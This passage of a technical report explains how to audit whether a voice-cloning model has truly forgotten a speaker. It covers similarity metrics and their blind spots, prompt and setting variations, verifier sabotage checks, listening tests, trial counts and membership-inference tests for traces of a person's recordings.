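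Both measures are based on criteria that European data-protection authorities use to decide whether data is anonymous, and the French authority, CNIL, has validated both measures. They are useful for testing a developer's claim that nobody can tell whose prompt produced an output, but less useful for checking whether a voice has been suppressed.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 2% of the outputs from a forget speaker's prompts are full clones and the rest sound like strangers. On the verifier that Kim and colleagues used, a full clone scores about 0.66 and a stranger about 0.09, so the mean SIM is

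$$0.02\times 0.66+0.98\times 0.09\approx 0.10$$

This is well inside the usual range for strangers, and better than the 0.169 that counts as the best published result on Voicebox. The other summary figures are hardly more informative. In the table below, the comparison group is real strangers' recordings scored against the person's own, and every clone scores higher than any stranger.

| Measure | Voice completely gone | 2% of outputs are clones |
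|---|---|---|
| Mean SIM | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| EER | 50% | 49.5% |
| Linkability, equal odds | 0 | 0.02 |
| Outputs accepted when 1% of strangers are | 1% | 3.0% |
| Outputs accepted when 0.1% of strangers are | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The first four rows would pass almost any audit. If each attempt were independent, someone who generated 100 outputs would still have an 87% chance of getting at least one clone.

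The last two rows report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The auditor first scores many strangers against the forget speaker and sets a strict threshold $t_\alpha$ that only a small share $\alpha$ of them exceed. The result is the share of the model's outputs that exceed the same threshold:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\alpha)=P\big(s>t_\alpha\mid \text{output from a forget speaker's prompt}\big)$$

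If the voice is gone, this share should be about $\alpha$. In the example, it is three times $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is 1% and 21 times $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is 0.1%, because a stricter threshold removes nearly all the strangers and leaves the clones.

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. One comparison of protected face records produced a few extreme scores, all from matching records. Such a score meant a match was nearly certain, but these scores were so rare that overall linkability was only 0.06. The researchers therefore recommend plotting local linkability across the whole range of scores as well as reporting the average.

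A low false-positive rate requires a lot of comparison data. Kim and colleagues based their range for strangers on 100 pairs. Only one of those pairs would score above a 1% threshold, and 100 pairs are too few to set a 0.1% threshold. An auditor with few pairs should choose a higher false-positive rate and report that choice. Listening to the highest-scoring outputs also helps, because a few clones are easy to hear even when there are too few to measure precisely.

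### A score for randomness

Kim and colleagues designed spk-ZRF (speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting) specifically for unlearned voice-cloning models, to check whether the replacement voice is random.

To compute it, the auditor generates each test sentence $y_i$ twice. The unlearned model $\theta^-$ speaks it with a prompt $x_i$ from the speaker, and the original model $\theta$ speaks it without any prompt, which produces a random voice. A softmax function then turns each output's speaker embedding into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. Call these lists $p_i$ and $q_i$, and their average $m_i$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different they are:

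$$\mathrm{JSD}_i=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m_i)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,m_i)$$

The score is 1 minus the average divergence over $n$ sentences:

$$\text{spk-ZRF}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}_i$$

A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the model chooses voices as randomly as the original does without a prompt.

In practice, spk-ZRF barely changes. TGU cut the forget speakers' SIM from 0.708 to 0.169 but raised their spk-ZRF only from 0.846 to 0.871. The unmodified model scored 0.857 for retained speakers, whose voices it cloned faithfully, which is only 0.014 below TGU's score for voices it had almost completely suppressed. Ordinary fine-tuning left the forget speakers' voices almost intact but still raised the score by 0.007, more than a quarter of TGU's gain.

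Lee and colleagues' steering method also produced only a small change in spk-ZRF on F5-TTS, raising it from 0.925 to 0.929 while lowering SIM from 0.657 to 0.477. The unmodified F5-TTS scored higher for randomness than Voicebox did after successful unlearning, so the score can't be compared between models either.

A narrow range would matter less if the score were consistent, and some evidence suggests it is. In a statistical test of whether the methods differed, spk-ZRF separated them at least as reliably as SIM did. But divergence maximisation, which produced noise, had by far the lowest spk-ZRF and may account for much of that separation. An auditor also can't tell from statistical significance whether a rise of 0.025 is enough.

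spk-ZRF has deeper problems because it applies softmax to speaker embeddings. Softmax was made for scores that stand for alternatives, such as the words a model might say next, and the numbers in a speaker embedding aren't alternatives. The result also depends on how large those numbers are, which cosine similarity ignores. For example, the embeddings $(0.1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.1,0.1)$ point in opposite directions, but their spk-ZRF is 0.99, almost a perfect match, when the divergence is measured in bits. Multiplying every number by 50 lowers the spk-ZRF to nearly 0, although the cosine is still −1.

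A score of 1 is not a realistic target either. Two voices chosen independently at random will usually differ, so even a perfectly random model scores below 1, by an amount that neither paper reports. A model that always answered in the same average voice, which is the behaviour the score was meant to detect, might even score higher than a random one, because an average voice is closer to most other voices than they are to each other.

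Linkability tests randomness more directly. The auditor generates several outputs from each of many forget speakers' prompts, then compares the similarity scores of pairs that came from the same person's prompts with those of pairs that came from different people's. If the replacement voices are random, the two groups of scores should have the same distribution and linkability should be near zero. If the model gave each person a fixed substitute voice, linkability would be close to 1. One fixed voice for everybody would also give zero, so the auditor should check that outputs from the same prompt differ from one another as much as strangers' voices do.

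### Comparing retained and forgotten speakers

Lertpetchpun and colleagues use AUC to measure how often retained speakers' outputs match their own prompts better than forget speakers' outputs do. This retain–forget AUC detects methods that damage cloning for everyone, such as their prompt filter.

Even a perfect filter, given the correct identities, reached an AUC of only 0.87 to 0.93, depending on the speakers, so 1 is not a realistic target. Some clones of retained speakers are poor, and some substitute voices happen to resemble the person they replace, so the two groups' scores overlap even when the filter makes no mistakes.

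An AUC above that ceiling is a warning sign. For one forget speaker from outside the training data, the perfect filter had an AUC of 0.93. Encoder-guided poisoning with a triplet loss reached 0.99, but its speech was badly distorted. Teacher-guided poisoning reached only 0.90, but it was the better result because its speech was clear and its forget score of 0.64 was close to the filter's 0.61.

The AUC before unlearning also varies. It was 0.59 for that speaker, because the model happened to clone this person slightly less well than the retained speakers, and 0.46 for 15 speakers from outside the training data. An auditor should therefore report the AUC for the original model and for a perfect filter alongside the unlearned model's.

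Even then, the AUC measures only the difference between two groups. If retained speakers all scored 0.70 and forget speakers all scored 0.60 on Kim and colleagues' verifier, the AUC would be 1 even though the model would still be cloning speakers in both groups.

### Resemblance to others on the list

Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM) is the measure that Lertpetchpun and colleagues use to check whether one forget speaker's prompt produces another's voice. For each output $u$ from a prompt by speaker $s_i$ in the forget set $F$, they compare its embedding $\phi(u)$ with the average embedding $\bar e_s$ of every other person in the set:

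$$\text{Avg-FSSIM}=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{|F|-1}\sum_{s\in F\setminus\{s_i\}}\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(u),\bar e_s\big)\right]$$

$$\text{Max-FSSIM}=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\max_{s\in F\setminus\{s_i\}}\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(u),\bar e_s\big)\right]$$

Max-FSSIM picks the closest match for each output, then averages over the outputs. Neither version applies when there is only one forget speaker, since there is nobody else to compare with.

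None of Lertpetchpun and colleagues' methods lowered Max-FSSIM, the closest-match score, from 0.91 for 15 speakers from the training data. With 100 speakers, the original model scored 0.94. Both scores are above the verifier's 0.86 threshold. They conclude that the model still leaks identities in the worst case, but the perfect filter had the same two scores. Every output used to calculate those scores was generated with a prompt from a retained speaker, so there was no forgotten person's prompt to leak. The scores may only reflect how closely an ordinary voice resembles the nearest of 14 or 99 other people.

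The highest score also rises as the list of people gets longer. If an unrelated voice has a 5% chance of matching any one person, its chance of matching at least one is 51% for 14 people and 99% for 99 people. Comparing outputs with averaged embeddings probably raises the scores further, because averaging removes some of the variation between a person's recordings. A threshold set for pairs of single recordings is then too easy to reach.

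One result did fall below the threshold. With 15 speakers from outside the training data, encoder-guided poisoning with a triplet loss lowered Max-FSSIM to 0.81, but the word error rate for those speakers was 18%. The outputs probably resembled the others less because they sounded less like natural speech.

Max-FSSIM is still useful with a suitable baseline. The auditor can compute it for genuine recordings of people who are not on the list and subtract that value from the model's score. If 0.91 is typical of unrelated voices, only the excess above 0.91 is evidence that the model is producing forgotten people's voices. With the perfect filter as the baseline, the worst result for 100 speakers was 0.95, which is 0.01 above the filter's 0.94.

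### A small set of scores

Mean SIM is still worth reporting, as long as it comes with reference points. An auditor can place it between the original model's score and a stranger's on the same verifier:

$$\text{remaining share}=\frac{\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{stranger}}}{\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{stranger}}}$$

This allows a rough comparison between studies that used different verifiers. For Kim and colleagues' ten speakers, the remaining share was 97% after retraining from scratch and 13% after TGU. For a single speaker on StyleTTS2, it was 56% after encoder-guided poisoning and −60% once the researchers added the triplet loss, which suggests distortion. The share can't be calculated for Lee and colleagues' method because they give no score for strangers. It is also unreliable if the original model could barely clone the person, as with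 Lee and colleagues' emotional recordings, because the denominator is then small.

An auditor checking suppression needs the first three rows of the table below. The last two apply only in the cases they name.

| Score | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Mean SIM and remaining share, with word error rate on the same clips | Shows the typical output and whether a low score is due to unclear speech |
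| Share of outputs accepted at a 1% false-positive rate, and at 0.1% if there is enough data | Finds occasional clones that the mean hides |
| Retained speakers' SIM and the retain–forget AUC, with the original model and a perfect filter for comparison | Shows whether the method affected only the people it was meant to |
| Linkability between outputs, if the developer claims that the replacement voice is random or untraceable | Detects a substitute voice that identifies the person, even if it sounds nothing like them |
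| Max-FSSIM minus its value for unrelated voices, if several people are on the list | Detects one forgotten person's prompt producing another's voice |

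## Testing whether the model still clones the voice

Even well-chosen scores can miss a voice the model can still clone if the auditor tries only a few easy prompts. The auditor therefore needs a fixed procedure, with comparisons that show whether the test could have found the voice. The auditor collects new recordings of the person, sets the texts in advance, generates speech under many conditions, scores it and asks people to listen to it. For comparison, the auditor repeats these steps on the original model and on other speakers.

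### Recordings and texts

The recordings must be ones that the developer did not use for unlearning. A method that trains on the person's recordings, such as TGU, may teach the model to react to those clips more than to the voice. Kim and colleagues held back five minutes of audio for each speaker and cut three-second prompts from it. Five minutes is enough for 100 such clips without overlap, but only 30 ten-second clips. It is better for the person to give the auditor recordings directly, made on different days, in different rooms and with different microphones, because clips that a developer holds back may come from the same sessions as the training clips and sound much like them.

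The auditor should reserve some recordings for scoring only. A cloning model can copy a prompt's background noise and microphone sound along with the voice, and a verifier may count the copied noise and microphone sound as similarity. Carbonneau and colleagues warn about such confounding factors, and Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, report that their video generator reproduces a recording's "acoustic quirks". They also score each output against the average embedding of four clips, the prompt and three others, which is a steadier target than a single clip. An auditor can also use an average but should leave the prompt out of it.

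The texts should be the same for every model and should not repeat sentences from the recordings, because shared words can raise the similarity score. They should include things an impostor would want to say. In *RVCBench*, which covers 18 open cloning models, robocall scripts raised the word error rate somewhat, while typos and odd formatting raised it much more. Badly formatted text is a poor test of forgetting, because garbled speech can get a low SIM in any voice.

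### Varying the prompt

Longer prompts usually produce better clones. In *RVCBench*, SIM rose quickly as prompts grew to about 8–12 seconds and more slowly after that, although the stronger models kept improving. TGU's forget SIM of 0.169 comes from three-second prompts, and Kim and colleagues report no results for longer ones. A downloaded podcast can supply far more than three seconds of a person's speech, so an auditor should try prompts of perhaps 3, 10 and 30 seconds.

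Poor recordings can affect the result in either direction. *RVCBench* found that every model cloned the target less well when a second speaker was mixed into the prompt, and the effect grew with the volume of the second voice. A low score from a noisy clip may therefore show only that the clip was bad. But noise could also stop a filter, or the unlearned model itself, from recognising the person. The auditor should give the original and unlearned models the same noisy clips. If both clone the voice, and the unlearned model did not do so from clean clips, the noise has defeated the protection.

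Some people use tools that add faint noise to their published recordings to prevent cloning. Two of these tools, SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC, lowered SIM for most of the models in *RVCBench*, and denoising the SPEC-protected clips did not restore it to normal in most cases. If the forget speaker has used a tool like this, the auditor needs the unprotected originals. Otherwise the developer will get credit for the effect of the noise.

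The original model may barely clone emotional speech, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, so an auditor should look for expressive clips that it does clone well. This matters most for actors and voiceover artists, whose public recordings may cover a wide range of styles.

The main published tests of suppression all used English speech. With a multilingual model, an attacker could supply a clip in one language and request speech in another, as *RVCBench* does with bilingual speakers of English and Mandarin. Nobody has shown that suppression trained on English prompts still works in that case. The auditor will also need a verifier that performs well in both languages.

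### Settings and random seeds

Kim and colleagues tested the TGU model at four values of $\alpha$, Voicebox's guidance strength, which amplifies the influence of the prompt and text.

| Guidance strength | Forget SIM | Retained SIM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0.265 | 0.552 | 0.287 |
| 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.583 | 0.385 |
| 0.7 (default) | 0.169 | 0.631 | 0.462 |
| 1.0 | 0.187 | 0.629 | 0.442 |

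The default gives the best result in every column. With guidance off, the score is 0.265, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the limit. It is above the upper quartile for strangers (0.17) but below the limit of 0.32 that Kim, Kang and colleagues use in their later paper. They measured 200 random pairs of real recordings and set the limit at the top of the normal range for different speakers, excluding outliers. The original model's score with guidance off would help settle the question, but Kim and colleagues do not report it.

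Forget SIM was lowest at 0.7 and higher at settings on either side, so an auditor can't test one extreme and assume it is the worst case. Other models have different controls, such as Mikheev and colleagues' video generator, which has one weight for following the text and another for imitating the voice. An attacker could raise only the second. The auditor should try combinations of every setting that the assumed attacker could change.

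The result also depends on the developer's settings. Lee and colleagues' steering method left a SIM of 0.462 when it acted on all layers and 0.567 when it acted on the fewest layers they tried. So the auditor has to test the configuration that customers receive, which may differ from the one in the developer's report.

The same prompt, text and settings can produce different speech each time because generation starts from random noise. Setting a random seed fixes that noise so that someone else can repeat the run. Kim, Kang and colleagues generated each test sample with three seeds and averaged the scores. Averaging gives a more stable result but can hide a clone. One output at 0.66 and two at 0.09 average 0.28, which is under the 0.32 limit, so an auditor should keep the score of every output.

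### Other ways to obtain the voice

A model may accept a voice sample for tasks other than text-to-speech, such as voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording while keeping the words. If a service offers this, the auditor should try it with a stranger's speech as the source and the forget speaker's voice as the target.

Voicebox can also repair a recording by regenerating a damaged stretch. Kim and colleagues tested this after unlearning, but only on retained speakers, for whom SIM was 0.641, compared with 0.666 for the original model. They do not report whether the unlearned model would fill a gap in a forget speaker's recording with that person's voice. It might, because the model can imitate the genuine speech on both sides of the gap. An auditor testing this should score only the regenerated part, since the genuine speech around it would raise the similarity.

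Some systems accept a speaker embedding or a saved profile, which could get past a filter that checks only audio. The video generator takes a clip and an embedding together, so an auditor could supply the forget speaker's voice through one and a stranger's through the other. If a developer has built a voice into the model by fine-tuning, as Gayanne Potter alleges, the most important test is to generate speech with each built-in voice, without a prompt, and compare it with the person's recordings.

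### Using several verifiers

Verifiers can rank two cloning systems differently. In Mikheev and colleagues' tests, a WavLM-based verifier scored XTTS-v2 above IndexTTS2, at 0.923 against 0.885. ECAPA-TDNN scored IndexTTS2 higher, at 0.695 against 0.575, as did Resemblyzer, at 0.854 against 0.816. If these had been one model's scores before and after unlearning, the developer could have made its cloning appear weaker or stronger by choosing the verifier.

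Picking the most accurate verifier does not solve this. Researchers usually choose a verifier by its equal error rate, but according to *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026), little research has explored how well that rate reflects people's finer judgments of similarity. A developer may also have used one verifier's scores to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. The final model may then score well because of that verifier's weaknesses, even if the developer acted honestly. The audit should include at least one verifier that the developer did not use.

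Someone can also sabotage a verifier. In *Ghost poisoning*, Mehlman and Narayanan (2026) trained verifiers to perform very badly for one chosen person, a "ghost speaker", while largely keeping their accuracy for everyone else. This raised the ghost speaker's equal error rate by a factor of 10 or 20 on three popular verifiers. If a verifier's normal rate were 2%, the ghost speaker's would be 20% to 40%, which is not far from guessing.

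In an audit, such a verifier could make an unchanged cloning model look as if it had forgotten someone, because the verifier would often fail to match the model's clones of that person to the person's recordings. The verifier's overall accuracy and the results for retained speakers would look normal. A dishonest developer who supplied the verifier could therefore pass the audit without unlearning anything.

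An auditor can detect a sabotaged verifier by scoring genuine recordings of the forget speaker against one another. If these pairs score much lower than same-speaker pairs from other people, the verifier does not work for this person. A more careful saboteur might train the verifier to fail only on synthetic speech, so the auditor should also check that it recognises the original model's clones of the person's voice. The auditor can make sabotage harder by getting the verifiers directly from their publishers and not telling the developer in advance which ones the audit will use.

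However, independent verifiers can share a weakness. *For Human Ears Only* describes VoiceSecure, a microphone module that alters speech so that software has trouble identifying the speaker but the speech still sounds natural to people. If a developer processed a model's output in a similar way, a clone might get low scores from every verifier and still be recognisable to a friend. For someone who paces sentences distinctively, an auditor could add U3D, a separate measure of rhythm that Carbonneau and colleagues propose.

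The auditor can set a threshold for each verifier and flag any output that at least one of them accepts. If the model had forgotten the voice, three verifiers that each accept 1% of strangers would flag at most 3% of outputs, few enough for people to listen to.

### Listening tests

Kim and colleagues' study used 25 listeners aged 20 to 45 with no background in audio work. They all used the same equipment in a quiet room, in sessions of under ten minutes. They rated how similar each output sounded to its prompt on a five-point scale. Forget speakers' outputs scored low after both SGU (1.45) and TGU (1.28), but retained speakers' outputs scored much lower after SGU (3.12) than after TGU (4.67). Listeners also compared the quality of the forget speakers' outputs with the original model's on a scale from −3 to 3. TGU scored −0.45, so its replacement voices sounded slightly worse.

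These averages are good evidence that TGU usually changes the voice, but they do not rule out occasional clones. A mean of 1.28 could arise if listeners gave 7% of the outputs a 5 and the rest a 1. The paper gives a spread of ±0.24, but whole-number ratings with a mean of 1.28 must vary more than that, so the figure can't describe individual ratings. An audit should report how many outputs listeners judged to be the same person's voice, as well as the average.

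Listeners may also find it easier to compare voices than to rate one on a scale. For *VoiceStar* (2025), a cloning model, researchers played listeners a reference recording and two others, A and B, and asked which speaker sounded more like the reference. They told listeners to judge the speaker, not the audio quality, and to allow for how a person's voice varies with what they are saying. In an audit, the reference could be the forget speaker, A an output from the unlearned model and B a stranger of the same sex and similar age, in random order. If the voice is gone, listeners should choose A about half the time. *VoiceStar*'s instructions also count recording conditions as part of similarity, and an auditor should change that.

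Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), cited by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, showed that listeners struggle to tell synthetic speech from genuine recordings. In an audit, listeners instead judge whether two recordings sound like the same person, so the instructions need not mention AI. Kim and colleagues' listeners rated the original model's clones of forget speakers as closer to the prompts than genuine recordings of the same people. Background sound and style probably contributed, but the result suggests that ordinary listeners readily accept a good clone.

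Strangers may miss a resemblance that friends or colleagues would notice, for instance in phrasing. A few people who know the voice well should listen too, without knowing which model produced which clip. All listeners should hear every flagged output and a random sample of the others, mixed with genuine recordings and the original model's clones. If they don't recognise the voice in the recordings and clones, their failure to recognise it in the unlearned model's outputs is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it.

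### Comparisons that show whether the test works

The auditor should use the same texts, settings and seeds for every comparison.

| Comparison | Expected result | Likely problem if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with the forget speaker's prompts | High scores | The prompts or settings are too weak to test forgetting |
| Genuine recordings of the forget speaker against one another | About the same as other people's | The verifier does not work for this person |
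| Genuine recordings of strangers against the forget speaker's | Low scores | The threshold needs to be higher for this voice |
| Unlearned model with retained speakers' prompts | About the same as the original model's | Unlearning has damaged cloning in general |
| Unlearned model with soundalikes' prompts | About the same as the original model's | The model blocks people who did not ask for it |

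The original model's scores can vary a lot between people. Before unlearning, the first three forget speakers in Kim, Kang and colleagues' tests scored 0.721, 0.674 and 0.866. An auditor who used the group average as everyone's starting score would misjudge how far each person's score had fallen.

TGU hardly affected the soundalikes in Kim and colleagues' tests. For every retained prompt, the researchers also compared its closest similarity to any forget speaker's prompt with how well the TGU model cloned it. If the model were confusing soundalikes with forget speakers, a closer resemblance should lead to a worse clone. The correlation was instead slightly positive, at 0.14, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. This is reassuring overall, but most retained speakers do not sound much like a forget speaker, so a few blocked soundalikes would barely change the correlation. An auditor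 should therefore report the closest soundalikes one by one.

Kim and colleagues compared the model's output for each soundalike only with that person's own prompt. An auditor should also compare it with the forget speaker's recordings, and that output should be no more similar to those recordings than the soundalike's real speech is.

A developer might prefer to demonstrate suppression on volunteers whose recordings were never in the training data. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspected that these volunteers' voices would be easier to suppress, because training shapes a model more directly around the voices it includes. On StyleTTS2, all four of their retraining variants separated forget speakers from retained speakers better when the forget speakers were not in the training data. The table shows the AUC for two of the variants and the original model.

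| Model | One speaker, in training data | One speaker, outside it | 15 speakers, in training data | 15 speakers, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| TGP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| EGP | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In the one-speaker test, the original model already cloned the outside speaker less well, which gave that speaker an advantage. The 15 outside speakers had no such advantage but still ended up with the higher AUC, though for EGP the difference was only 0.01. This pattern counts against relying on outside volunteers, although the two groups came from different parts of the dataset and the study used one verifier and no human listeners.

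### How many trials are enough

Suppose an auditor generates $n$ outputs and finds no clones. If each output independently had a probability $p$ of being a clone, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest clone rate that the test has not ruled out with 95% confidence:

$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 outputs, this is about 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate still has a $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$ chance of getting at least one clone.

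| Trials with no clones | Highest rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance of a clone in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Generating 6,000 short clips is practical for most models, but people can listen to only a fraction of them, so the verifiers have to narrow them down. A threshold that accepts 1% of strangers will flag about three outputs in 300 even if the voice is gone, so a flagged output should count as a clone only if listeners confirm it. Verifiers and listeners will also miss some clones. The auditor can estimate how many by running the original model's clones through the same process. If the process catches only 80% of them, finding no clones in 300 trials rules out rates above about 1.25% rather than 1%.

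The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and trials from one person are not. Outputs from the same clip share its noise, its pitch and whatever makes the model recognise or miss the speaker. Clips from the same recording session resemble one another for similar reasons. Statisticians often estimate the loss of information with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

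Here $m$ is the number of outputs per clip, and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If $\rho$ is 0.2, 300 outputs from 10 clips, with 30 seeds each, are equivalent to only about 44 independent trials, and the highest rate not ruled out rises from 1% to 6.6%. The same number of outputs from 100 clips, with three seeds each, is equivalent to about 214 trials, and the limit is 1.4%. Collecting more clips is therefore much better than running more seeds.

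Nobody has published a value of $\rho$ for unlearned cloning models, and a test that finds no clones gives no direct estimate of it. The auditor can roughly estimate it by comparing how much the SIM scores vary within clips and between them. For the mean SIM, *RVCBench* avoids the need for $\rho$ by drawing speakers at random 1,000 times, keeping all the recordings of each speaker drawn, and measuring how much the mean changes. With a single forget speaker, an auditor could draw recording sessions instead. Resampling doesn't work for a count of zero clones, because every new draw will also contain none.

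The trials also have to cover the varied prompts, settings and routes, but spreading them evenly can hide a weak condition. Suppose an auditor divides 300 trials evenly among ten conditions, and one condition produces clones 5% of the time while the others produce none. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 trials in that condition will produce a clone. Even if some do, the overall rate will be only about 0.5%, while an attacker who finds the weak condition can use it every time. The auditor should therefore run a first round to find the condition with the highest similarity scores, then run the full number of trials there with new clips and seeds.

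## Testing for traces of the person's recordings

Cloning tests can't verify that the influence of a person's recordings was removed, because even a model retrained without them clones the person well. Auditors instead have to rely on models usually fitting their training data slightly better than similar data they never processed. Membership inference uses this gap to tell whether a model trained on a given recording or person. After unlearning, the auditor needs to know whether the model behaves like one that never trained on the person, or whether the training or the attempt to undo it left a trace.

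### A recording or a person

Someone who suspects a company of training a model on a leaked voice message can use that message to test the model directly. Most people have only some recordings of themselves and don't know which ones, if any, the company used. They need to know whether the model trained on any recording of them. Chen, Zhang and Song (2023) argue in *SLMIA-SR* that this speaker-level question is more useful because the recordings a person can supply are rarely the ones in the training set. A developer who removes one message but keeps the person's other recordings could also pass a test for the message but fail a test for the person.

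*Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) found that testing whether a recording was in the training data calls for different evidence from testing whether a speaker was. The researchers trained a speech recogniser on 300 hours of audiobooks. To test for recordings, they compared used and unused recordings by the same speakers. To test for speakers, they compared new recordings by people in the training data with recordings by people outside it. The recogniser's transcription mistakes identified used recordings with 69.8% accuracy, and using its loss, the error that training minimises, raised this to 86.8%. For speakers, using the loss gave 75.9% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for the mistakes. The researchers suggest that this is because training reduces the loss on particular recordings regardless of who is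 speaking.

A model may also retain what the person said. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026) treats this as a separate problem and tests for it with voices the model was not trained on.

### Early tests on recognition models

*The Audio Auditor* (Miao, Xue and colleagues, 2019) introduced the speaker-level test for voice services. Its auditor works with a speech recogniser that returns only a transcript, without confidence scores or details of its design. The auditor submits several recordings of one person and compares each transcript with the correct text. It notes how similar the two are, which characters are missing or extra, how long the recording is and how fast the person speaks. To learn how these measurements differ for people in the training data, the researchers trained shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target,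 on data they chose themselves.

The auditor was right 78.81% of the time, and 75.38% of the time with only nine recordings per person. In a small trial on Apple's Siri, its accuracy exceeded 80%. These results show that even plain transcripts contain traces of the training data, but a test that is wrong about one time in five is weak grounds for accusing a company of using one person's voice.

The shadow models also have to resemble the target. When Teixeira and colleagues used a shadow model with the same architecture as the target, they identified speakers from transcription mistakes with 77.1% accuracy. With a different architecture, accuracy fell to 64.3%. An auditor who has to guess the architecture may therefore miss a trace.

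Chen and colleagues studied speaker-recognition models, including those that companies use to identify callers. Training pulls one person's embeddings together and pushes different people's apart, so the embeddings of people in the training data should form tighter, more isolated clusters than those of strangers. The researchers measured this with 103 features. Using ten recordings per person, none from the training set, their attack identified 10.2% of training speakers on average while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other people. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the developer used a person's recordings, but the attack misses about nine in ten such people.

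### Testing a cloning model from outside

A voice-cloning model tends to copy a person's voice slightly more closely if it was trained on recordings of that person. Cai and colleagues built their attack on this difference. The attacker only needs to be able to submit prompts and text and collect the audio.

The researchers first compared five kinds of query to decide what to ask the model to say. They used a known recording and its transcript.

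| Query | Voice prompt | Text to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | The whole recording | Its full transcript |
| Continuation | The first half | The transcript of the second half |
| Partial reference | A random half | The transcript of that half |
| Audio perturbation | The whole recording with added noise | The full transcript |
| Text perturbation | The whole recording | The transcript with half its main words replaced by similar-sounding ones |

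The researchers expected recitation to work best because it gives the model the fullest cue to whatever it has memorised, and every word of the output has a counterpart in the original. On CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK, a collection of short English sentences read by 110 people, recitation had an AUC of 0.980 for speakers and 0.896 for individual recordings. Text perturbation came close for speakers, at 0.971, but reached only 0.837 for recordings. The other three queries scored between 0.690 and 0.746 for recordings.

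To test for a speaker, the auditor has the model recite several recordings, joins the outputs and computes a single speaker embedding from them. The auditor does the same with the originals and takes the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Joining the clips helps because speaker verifiers are unreliable on short audio. On XTTS-v2, it gave an AUC of 0.841, while averaging separate embeddings gave 0.772. This test needs no shadow model, but the test for a single recording does, because it compares the two versions moment by moment and uses a trained classifier to interpret the match.

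The speaker test worked on all three cloning models in the study. It was least accurate on XTTS-v2, with an AUC of 0.841 on VCTK and 0.949 on a collection of British dialects. On the dialect recordings, its AUC was close to 1 for both CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS. The test also improved with more recordings of the person. On CosyVoice2, the AUC rose from about 0.87 with one recording to nearly 1 with seven to nine, and the share of training speakers detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 47% to 95%.

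These figures may be higher than someone would get without the recordings the developer used. Cai and colleagues drew their test clips from the same pool as the training data without excluding the clips they had trained on. If half of the 50 speakers in each test were in the training set, the models had trained on about half of those speakers' VCTK recordings and about 80% of their dialect recordings, so many test clips were probably training clips too. The researchers attribute the stronger dialect results to more distinctive accents, but greater overlap could also explain them. An auditor should repeat the test with recordings made after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data.

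The strength of the trace depended on which part of the model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning only CosyVoice2's spectrogram network left nearly as strong a trace of the speaker as fine-tuning the whole model, while fine-tuning only its language model left a weaker one, with an AUC of 0.728. The trace of individual recordings was stronger after fine-tuning the language model (AUC 0.818) than after fine-tuning the spectrogram network (0.685). A developer who applied unlearning only to the language model might therefore remove much of the trace of particular recordings but leave most of the trace of the speaker.

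A service can also weaken the test without removing anything from the model. When the researchers cut each prompt to its first fifth, the speaker AUC fell to 0.695, although the weights were unchanged. Audible background noise had less effect, with an AUC of 0.923. The auditor should therefore send prompts straight to the model, or at least find out how the service changes them before the model receives them.

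The researchers ran all of these tests on models they had just fine-tuned, before any attempt at unlearning. They did not test for speakers in the original large training set, where the trace is probably much fainter. If we again assume an even split, each VCTK speaker supplied about 12 minutes of speech, or 4% of the fine-tuning data. The ten people in Kim and colleagues' Voicebox experiment supplied about 20 minutes each, but each person's speech was only one part in 150,000 of the training data. The test suits a voice built by fine-tuning, as Iona may have been, provided that the model accepts voice prompts. It may find no trace of someone whose podcast was among millions of hours of training speech.

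### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the guarantee behind Shamsabadi and colleagues' anonymiser, can limit what any attack finds, but the developer has to build it into the training. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps how much each training example can change the weights in one step and then adds random noise. The resulting guarantee bounds how much more often an attack can flag members of the training set than non-members:

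$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

TPR is the share of members that the attack flags, FPR is the share of non-members it flags, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee.

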